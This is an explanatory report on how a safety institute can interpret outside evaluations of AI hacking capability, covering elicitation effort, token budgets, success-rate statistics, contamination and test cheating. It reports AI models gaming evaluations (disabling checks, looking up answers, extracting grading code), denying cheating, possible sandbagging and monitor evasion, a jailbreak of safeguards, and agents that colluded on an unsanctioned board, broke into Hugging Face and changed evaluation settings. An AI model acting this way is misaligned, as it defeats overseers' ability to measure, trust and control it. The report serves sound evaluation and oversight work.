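Developers have tried to define in their safety frameworks when a model has changed enough to need new tests. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework gave no numbers. Its triggers included a significant change in how customers could use a model, such as the ability to fine-tune it, and an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

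Outsiders could in principle check numerical triggers. But a newer snapshot that arrived a month later, like the one of Mythos Preview, would fall within the time limits and might well fall within the compute limits too. OpenAI's last trigger is meant to catch that sort of jump, but it is somewhat circular, since someone has to test the update to learn that the gain was large. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do. A receiving body shouldn't assume that a developer would have retested a model after an important change.

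The institute is better off keeping its own list of changes that call for new tests. AISI has suggested new tests when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds tools, a longer context window or fine-tuning, and when outside advances let users get more out of an unchanged model. The last is easy to forget. A null result can go out of date without any change to the weights if someone else publishes a better scaffold.

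### From a snapshot without safeguards to the product on sale

Suppose an evaluator tests a model snapshot that does not refuse requests and reports that it took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The ministry, however, wants to know about the product on sale.

The tested model and the product may have different weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that developers use separate post-training to create "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests. If the institute tested such a model, it shares a base model with the product but was post-trained differently, and the institute should ask how both score on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the scores are close, the hacking skill probably carries over. If the helpful-only version does worse, 60% may be an underestimate for the product. Some tests also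 combine results from several models. According to OpenAI, CAISI's experts tested launch versions of GPT-5.5 and switched to a version with reduced refusals whenever they met a refusal.

The institute then has to account for the product's safeguards. If they stop 95% of attempts, a user's chance of success on each attempt is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred would be 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95%, though account bans would lower that. A good jailbreak would bring the chance back close to 60% per attempt. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop one that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

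OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept AISI from verifying the final set-up. A body that receives results like these can tell its ministry that the underlying model can take over networks like the one in the test. It can't say how hard it would be for a customer to make the product do so, and it should report that AISI couldn't verify the final set-up.

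If the snapshot had failed all ten attempts, the result would apply to the product somewhat more readily, because safeguards rarely make a model more capable. The institute would still have to make sure that the product had not been trained further, run at a higher reasoning setting or given better tools than the snapshot.

### Why the released version is not enough

Evaluators who wait for the final version and test only that can miss harm a model does before its release. Developers use new models in their own research and coding, and staff may work with a version that the public never sees. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In those cases, a result on a snapshot without safeguards reflects internal use better than a test of the finished product.

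Tests of the final version also don't show how the model came to behave well. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in ways that were easy to detect, which METR found somewhat reassuring. If a later model did this much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to evade the monitors. METR thinks no ordinary pre-release test could settle this, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess training runs, reviewing sensitive material and publishing only their conclusions. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn.

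*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes testing models earlier, before developers use them internally. A developer would file a hash of each snapshot with an auditor and wait, at first for ten days and perhaps eventually ninety, before using the snapshot internally for anything except safety tests. Training could continue in the meantime. One variant would start the clock from any earlier snapshot that was "sufficiently similar" to the one in use, which raises the same problem the EU has of deciding what counts as similar. The filed hashes would at least give later evaluators a record of which snapshots existed and when, though someone would need access to the weights to match a model to its hash.

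The objection is a good reason to test earlier as well and to keep old results, but an early result is a poor guide to the product, as the Claude Opus 4 case shows. When a model changes, people should stop quoting an auditor's outdated finding for the new version, but the finding remains true of the old one. The old snapshot may still be running inside the company, and if its weights are open, it may be on thousands of other computers that no update will reach. If an early snapshot has a dangerous capability, the institute should also ask for direct evidence that later training removed it and did not just teach the model to refuse.

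## How hard the evaluator tried to bring out the capability

Even with the right snapshot, the institute can't yet tell whether Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because the model lacked the skill or because AISI didn't bring it out. A null result means little until the reader knows how much work the evaluator put into elicitation.

### What an evaluator does to get the best from a model

The evaluator usually starts with the prompt. It runs a few tasks, reads what the model did, and rewrites any instruction that the model misread or that led it to answer in a format the scoring program can't handle.

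The model also needs tools. To attack a network, it needs at least a command line, and preferably the scanning and password-cracking programs that a human attacker would install. The scaffold feeds the output of each command back to the model. On long tasks, the record of this work soon becomes longer than the model can take in, so many scaffolds now use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with the model's own summary.

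Scaffold settings can change a score severalfold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, turning on compaction and letting models keep their earlier reasoning tripled scores on the public games and cut the text the models wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but both settings are on in its products, so a test without them measures a weaker system than customers already have.

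The evaluator then chooses a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before each step, and a token budget for the whole attempt. More reasoning effort usually improves performance, up to a point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI researchers, allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per step because accuracy on one benchmark reportedly peaks at that amount.

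If the model fails, the evaluator can restart the task or let the model submit another answer in the same run. On some tests, extra submissions help much more if the evaluator tells the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that extra submissions raised the score by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 points without it.

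For dangerous tasks, the evaluator also has to get past the model's refusals, ideally by using a helpful-only version from the developer. Training a model not to refuse can damage it, as McCaslin and colleagues' example showed, so it is worth checking that the helpful-only version still does well on harmless tasks.

Fine-tuning is the most expensive method. The evaluator trains the model further on examples of similar tasks, which can bring out skills that prompting didn't. Outside evaluators often can't do this, because they need the weights or a training service from the developer. Fine-tuning can also teach the model new skills. If a few dozen examples are enough to produce a skill, the model probably had it already, but after a hundred thousand it would be hard to tell. For an open-weight model, it hardly matters whether the skill was already there, since an attacker can do the same training.

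### Tuning on some tasks and reporting on others

All this trial and error can make a score too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and each prompt gives the model a 50% chance on every question. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. If the evaluator reports that score, it will overstate the model's ability, because the model will get only about 50% on new questions with the same prompt.

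The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets before starting:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts, settings and tools
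- an evaluation set, typically the other 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished and which alone produces the reported score.

The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. Safety tests tend to be small. For example, AISI's suite of short cyber tasks had 71 tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study. The recommended split would leave 14 to 21 tasks for the final score, and if a model solved half of 20 tasks, its score would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. An evaluator with few tasks therefore has to choose between a biased score and a very imprecise one.

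A simulated network such as Cooling Tower is a single task, so AISI can't split it into one part for tuning and another for testing. Tuning and testing on the same network is fair if the claim is only that some set-up lets the model take over *this* network, since real attackers also adjust their methods to the target. AISI then only needs to make sure that nobody put part of the solution in the prompt. If the claim is that the model can take over networks of this kind, AISI would have to tune on one network and test on another.

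Tuning on the reported tasks biases the score upward, which is harmless for a null result. If the model still fails, the institute can be slightly more confident that the model lacks the skill.

### What repeated attempts can show

If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, it fails *k* attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The probability of at least one success is therefore

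1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

The same reasoning shows how little a run of failures proves. After *n* failures in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the success rate at which such a losing streak would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

For ten failures, this is the 26% mentioned earlier. At that rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is 5%, and the chance of 20 in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. An attacker who makes 20 attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. So a test with no successes in ten runs can't rule out a model that almost always gets in within 20. The model's true success rate may be zero, and 26% is only the highest rate that remains plausible given the data.

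Thirty failures lower the bound to about 10%, and a hundred lower it to about 3%. It takes 299 failures to get below 1%. In AISI's tests of short cyber tasks, the average run cost about $10, so 299 runs would cost about $3,000 for one task and over $200,000 for all 71 tasks.

The formulas assume that the runs are independent and use the same set-up and budget. If a broken tool stops the model in every run, ten failures give no more evidence than one. The bound also accounts only for bad luck in the runs, not for an attacker whose better scaffold or extra tokens may give the model a much higher *p* than it had in the evaluator's runs.

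Putting an average over many tasks into the first formula is also a mistake. If a model that scores 20% has a 20% chance on every task, five attempts will raise its score to 67%. But if it always solves one task in five and never solves the rest, more attempts won't raise its score at all. The institute needs the success rate on each task to know which case applies.

An evaluator with a fixed budget must also choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the full budget with ten runs using a tenth each, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, they raised it only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse, though the test had only 12 problems. Splitting the budget seems to help only when each run is still long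 enough to make progress. The study didn't make this comparison for hacking, but a network attack takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, so ten short failed runs are probably weaker evidence of inability there than they seem.

### How much the token budget changes the result

AISI has measured the effect of the token budget most thoroughly for hacking. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens per task. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the last. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's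 contribution from the model's.

A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, converts this into the length of task a model can manage, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

Tasks that take humans longer also take models more tokens, so a low token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones", a network takeover that would take a human about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have reported that no model could take over the network, and a reader could easily have mistaken the effect of the cap for a limit on the models' ability.

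The distortion also grows over time, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that the trend in the best models' cyber skills over the past year was about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A cap that was high enough for last year's models may be too low for this year's. An evaluator who keeps the old cap to make scores comparable should also run the new model with a higher one.

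Giving a model more tokens doesn't raise its score on every test. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity and compared their scores at evaluators' usual token budget and at a larger one.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
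| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The two software tests gained little partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where scores barely moved when the budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes. A model that is hacking can see whether an exploit works, but one that answers a medical question without any tools has no such check. So the institute can't apply one minimum budget to every kind of test, and should be especially suspicious of low token caps in hacking tests.

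### How to tell whether the effort was enough

A good report shows the success rate at several budgets. If it was still rising when the evaluator stopped, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log<sub>10</sub>(2).

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g is the expected gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if the trend continues. A model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million has a slope of 3/0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat if the slope is below 1 point. By that rule, all ten models they looked at were still improving on AISI's short cyber tasks at 50 million tokens.

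This rule is so strict that two extra successes among the suite's 355 runs (71 tasks, five runs each) are enough to put a model over the threshold. The institute should therefore ask for the slope itself, because a slope of 10 points means the evaluator stopped too early, while a slope of 2 could be noise.

A flat curve is reassuring only if the institute knows why it is flat. On "The Last Ones", the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both flattened before the 100-million-token cap. Sonnet seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A time limit, a cap on the number of steps or a scaffold that loses track of earlier work can also flatten a curve.

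The institute can also compare the evaluator's score with the developer's best score on the same test. Developers know their models and often have better scaffolds, so a much lower score from the evaluator suggests that it missed some of the model's capability. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators specific advice on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, so that they don't test only a stripped-down version. Matching scores show only that the evaluator tried as hard as the developer, since both may have used the same inadequate prompt.

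Reading the failed runs is slower but more informative, because it shows what stopped the model. If the model refused, misread the task or lost its connection, the failure is weak evidence about its skill. Simply counting how the failed runs ended also helps. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were right, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% of failed runs ended that way, and nearly all the others ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. A bigger token budget might fix some of the TerminalBench failures, but the SWE-Bench Pro failures would need a different prompt or a fresh start, and even those might not work.

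An evaluator can also test its own methods on a model with a known hidden ability. Researchers train a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. A separate team that doesn't know the password then tries to bring out the ability. If the team fails, its null results on other models deserve less trust. If it succeeds, its methods work on at least one kind of hidden skill. But a skill that researchers hid may be easier to find than one that needs an unusual scaffold, or one that a model conceals by deliberately underperforming.

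Few reports will include all these checks. The rising curve and the failed runs are the ones to insist on, because any evaluator who kept logs can supply both without running another test.

### What another institute could take from Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was cut short by an infrastructure fault.

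The formula for failures works for successes too. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% *lower* bound of 0.05<sup>1/12</sup>, or 78%, on the success rate. For GPT-6 Astra the bound is 76%, or 66% if the institute counts the interrupted run as a failure. So both models could do this reliably under AISI's conditions, and nobody needs to repeat the test to rule out luck.

The test conditions limit what the institute can tell grid operators. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems, though no login credentials. Thesis9 reports that AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker were already inside.

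The institute can therefore say that a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards and with a foothold in a fairly well-defended company network, can probably take over the network if nobody intervenes. It can't say that the model could have got in from the internet, or that a customer could make the public version take over a network. Active defenders may change the result a great deal. In Irregular's September tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short network-attack challenges but only 52% on challenges in evading detection, hardly better than Sol's 51%.

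That is enough for the institute to advise operators to assume that an intruder can move quickly through the network, and to have people ready to respond to alarms at night. It doesn't have to retest first, because these precautions make sense even if the success rate on a real network is much lower than 78%. A retest would also be hard to arrange, because AISI needed five months to build the network. The runs themselves would cost little: GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, so twelve more would cost about $2,000. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately. If the institute has a question, it would do better to ask AISI for those results than to build its own network.

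Sol's failure is much weaker evidence. Thesis9 notes AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even twelve failures, as many runs as GPT-6.2 Astra had, would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22% per attempt. Sol is also hardly harmless, since it had averaged 94% on Irregular's network-attack challenges.

The institute can conclude from the failure that Sol was much worse than its successors on this network. Irregular's short challenges had mostly hidden this difference because Sol was already close to the top score. If the setup error gave Sol the same extra access, the failure is slightly more informative, because Sol failed even with a head start. But if the ministry wanted to let grid operators keep using weaker defences because attackers only had Sol, the institute would need to know the number of attempts, the budget, how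 far Sol got at each budget and what stopped it. It should ask Irregular the same questions before relying on the company's null result for GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets.

### Whether evaluators can try too hard

One objection is that this effort exaggerates the danger, because few criminals have tens of millions of tokens for each attempt, a team to tune the scaffold and a copy of the model that never refuses. OpenAI accepts a version of this objection for tests of safeguards, where too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

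The objection is weak as far as money goes. At a cap of 50 million tokens, the average run in AISI's tests cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A successful run on Zero Energy typically cost more, but Constantin reports that the median cost fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. Organised criminals and hostile states can afford any of these amounts. They can also keep working on a model for months after its release, while evaluators sometimes get only days. A null result from a test with a small, "realistic" budget will also go out of date as soon as prices fall.

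The objection is stronger when it concerns access and feedback. Most people can't fine-tune a closed model or get a version without refusals. Telling a model whether each answer is right is realistic in hacking, where the attacker finds out anyway. It is much less realistic in biology, where it may take weeks in a laboratory to learn that a protocol doesn't work. A failed attack in a simulation costs a few dollars in tokens, but on a real network it may also set off an alarm, after which the defenders close the hole and *p* falls. The formula for repeated attempts then overestimates the chance of success.

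Eliciting less would be a mistake, because nobody can work out afterwards what a fuller effort would have found. The evaluator should try as hard as it can and also report what the model achieved with less effort. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high-effort results are informative about well-resourced attackers and the low-effort results about everyone else.

Irregular's measure, cost per success, is the total money spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult tasks, this cost first falls and then rises as the budget per attempt grows. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste tokens after the model has gone wrong. A sensible attacker would stop each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest.

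This can make short attempts more dangerous than they look. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If those were its chances on a single task, retrying with the small budget would use at most 40 million tokens per success on average, while the large budget could use up to 167 million. An evaluator who reported only the 5% would make the approach that needs fewer tokens look like the lesser threat. But if the 5% meant that the model always solved one task in 20 and never the other 19, short retries would not help with those 19, and only a longer run could show whether the model can solve them.

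Power grid operators have to expect attackers who can pay for long runs, so the institute should base its advice to them on the scores at the highest budget AISI tested, and tell them if the score was still rising at that budget. For a small business worried about petty criminals with ordinary accounts, the scores at lower budgets with the safeguards on would be a better guide.

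## Whether the model had seen the answers or cheated

AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower. Because the model succeeded, nobody had to ask whether AISI had tried hard enough, but a model can sometimes pass a test without having the skill the test should measure.

A model can have seen the answers or cheated in three ways. The test questions, their answers or close copies may have been in its training data, which evaluators call contamination. The model may find the answers during the test, on the internet or in a file left in the test environment. Or it may exploit the scorer, for example by deleting a check that its code kept failing. Contamination happens before the test and usually leaves no trace in the logs. The other two are cheating, and a careful reader of the logs can often catch them.

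### Correcting a score for leaked questions

Suppose that a share *c* of the questions leaked into the training data and that the model always solves those. If it solves a share *p* of the other questions, its observed score is

s = c + (1 − c)p.

Solving for *p* gives

p = (s − c)/(1 − c).

If the model scores 70% and 20% of the questions leaked, its success rate on unseen questions is 62.5%. The rate falls to 50% if 40% leaked and to 25% if 60% leaked. These figures assume that the leaked questions were no easier than the rest and that the model remembers all of them. If it solves only 80% of the leaked questions, the rate with 20% leaked rises from 62.5% to 67.5%.

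Evaluators rarely know *c*. Outsiders usually can't search the training data because developers seldom publish it. A developer can search its own data for the exact wording of a question, but that search will miss translations, paraphrases and forum posts that discuss the solution.

A developer can also train a model for a test without having seen the questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's estimates for models in the range of 1 to 4 hours, where the best models of 2025 were, were based on only 14 tasks, and that the topic of each task was public. A developer could raise its model's score by training on cybersecurity contests, perhaps without meaning to. The model would be better at such contests, but METR's figure would overstate its ability in other software work. The formula can't correct for this, because *c* is zero.

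Evaluators can estimate *c* by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The model's score on those estimates *p*, and the share that leaked is then (s − p)/(1 − p). But this takes many questions. If a model scores 70% on 100 old questions and 62.5% on 100 new ones, the gap could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 13 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the evaluator would need roughly 600 questions in each set, and most safety tests are far smaller.

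Rewording the old questions, or changing the names and numbers in them, takes less work than writing new ones. If the score drops, the model had probably memorised the wording. Even if it doesn't, the model may have learned how to solve the questions from a leaked answer.

Evaluators can also compare the model's scores on questions written before and after its training data ends. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, describes OpenAI's internal hacking test, ExploitBench (June–August 2026), as an answer to the objection that models saw historical vulnerabilities in training. The GPT-6 Astra model came out in September, so an outsider would need to know when its last round of training ended to rely on those dates. The model may also score lower on newer questions because they are harder. The evaluator can check this by giving both sets to an older model trained before either existed. If the older model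 shows the same gap, a leak is probably not the cause.

### Why a score that is too high is not a safe error

All three faults usually make a model look more capable than it is. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that may seem like erring on the side of caution.

This reasoning fails when someone compares two models. Suppose 40% of a test's questions leaked into an old model's training data. The old model solves all of those and half of the rest, so it scores 70%. A new model has seen none of the questions and scores 68%. It appears slightly weaker, although it is much better at tasks that neither model has seen. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the provider could cite these scores as evidence that the new model is "similarly safe or safer", which is one step towards skipping an outside evaluation.

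An inflated score is also dangerous when people want to rely on the capability. A grid operator might use a model to look for security flaws in the grid because the model did well on a hacking test. If the model had looked up the test answers, the operator would be trusting it to find flaws that it can't find.

Contamination can eventually make a test useless. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, was long the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and that many of the problems they still failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. By then, a model could score higher because it was better at programming or because it had seen more of the benchmark.

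If the model fails a task even though the answer was in its training data, the institute has better reason to think the model lacks the skill than if the answer hadn't leaked.

### How often models cheat

In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. According to NIST, reviewer models read each transcript along with information about the intended solution, and CAISI counted a run as cheating if the reviewers' average confidence that the tested model had cheated was at least 5 out of 10.

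The cheating rates were mostly low. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model found the answer or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% succeeded because the model fetched a newer version of the code, and another 0.2% because it disabled the checks. The rate was at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models are supposed to exploit a particular known vulnerability. Some models instead crashed the server by flooding it, and NIST reports that the scorer counted this as a success.

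Averages like these can hide a problem with one model. All four Cybench cases came from OpenAI models, three from GPT-5 and one from o3, and NIST lists none for the other models tested. Other evaluators have found larger effects. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.

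The models in CAISI's logs are now old. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview, and reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber runs. The models searched for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the evaluation software for answers. AISI found no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had given models impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The results needn't conflict, because a model that can't solve a task honestly has more reason to look for a way round it. AISI also thinks that how often a model tries to cheat depends heavily on the details of its training.

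Some recent models cheat much more often than others. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported rates of 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be subtracted from a score on another test, because they include failed attempts and come from different tasks. But if an evaluator compares Hydrogen with Astra and nobody has read the logs, the comparison probably favours Hydrogen.

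Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts for all its published capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results. This is fairly good evidence that the successes on Cooling Tower and "The Last Ones" were genuine, though AISI can only rule out the kinds of cheating it knows how to recognise.

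METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full evaluation, including this review, typically takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator who had a model for three days has probably skipped some of that work, so the institute should ask how many runs the evaluator flagged, who read them and how they affected the score.

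Evaluators can prevent some cheating by cutting off the internet, but that can make a hacking test less realistic. AISI has left access on because a capable human attacker would have it. Such an attacker would look up published exploits for known vulnerabilities, but wouldn't find a walkthrough of a real company's network online. A test with internet access can still be sound if reviewers distinguish looking up an exploit from looking up a walkthrough of the test.

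### One model, three estimates

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the clearest case of cheating making a capability result unusable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

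The estimate depended on what METR did with the runs in which Sol cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The spread comes from how the evaluator counts runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model tries a hard task ten times, solves it honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats successfully five times. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluator excludes those runs. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed all five of those runs without cheating, which may be too harsh. Excluding them assumes that it would have done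 as well in them as in the other five, which is probably too generous if it cheats when it gets stuck. Excluding runs also leaves less data, and in Sol's case METR had none left for several of the long tasks that matter most.

The higher figures are also beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. How cheating is treated also changes Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, but at 71 hours it would be well ahead of Opus.

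METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So a receiving body that accepts this conclusion is relying partly on the developer's own results. If the body needs a number, it can quote the 11.3 hours as a cautious estimate of what Sol does within the rules, along with the interval and the results of the other two treatments. It shouldn't use the 11.3 hours as an upper limit on what Sol can do.

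METR adds that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore find different amounts of cheating in the same model even if both read every log. The difficulty remained in November, when METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the capabilities that matter for automating AI research as "getting harder to measure".

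### When agents go after the scoring system

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents supposedly isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

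This also affects runs in which no agent stole anything. If agents can share what they learn, their runs are no longer independent, and twelve successes may be one success copied eleven times. If agents can change the settings, a run may not have used the token cap or scoring rule given in the report. An evaluator also can't assume that a model doesn't know the grading code just because nobody has published it.

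dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that the breach on 19 July happened during runs of an evaluation called ExploitGym. An organisation that has an ExploitGym score from that month should ask OpenAI which runs it removed and whether anyone checked the other runs on the same computers.

OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. That is encouraging, as is Gray Swan's low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator still needs to read Astra's logs on other tests, because the loopholes there will be different.

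### Sharing a test without leaking it

Selective disclosure doesn't settle how to share a test, because the tasks an evaluator most wants to keep out of training data are often the ones another body most needs in order to repeat the test or check it for errors.

Even a private test leaks a little each time someone uses it, because the questions pass through the servers that run the model. METR therefore runs its private tasks on open models only through hosting companies that agree to keep no data.

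One compromise is to publish some tasks and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can then inspect the public tasks, and a model that does much better on those than on the secret ones has probably seen them before. The comparison works only if the evaluator assigned tasks to the two sets at random. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends an evaluation set for a different purpose, to stop evaluators from tuning on the tasks they report. That set guards against contamination only if it also stays secret.

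The owner of a test can also run it on another body's behalf. If our institute had access to a model that AISI had not tested, it could ask AISI to run Cooling Tower on that model and send back the logs. The tasks would stay with AISI, and the institute would get a result for the right snapshot. But any bug in Cooling Tower would affect the new result too, so the run would check the model without checking the test itself. The developer would also have to let AISI use the model.

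NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, which began in July 2026, uses sequestered testing, in which a neutral host keeps the tasks. Some participants supply datasets with tasks and others supply models. NIST treats the datasets and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret, and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

The programme is still far from answering the ministry's question. It launched with three tests, none of them for dangerous capabilities, and results from a single model, according to NIST's road map (2026). Participation is voluntary. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Even in its final form, the programme would handle only unclassified data, so the most sensitive questions about weapons would need another host. A safety institute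 could still copy the arrangement. It would suit question-and-answer tests better than simulated networks, which are harder to move to a host and give a model many more ways to cheat.

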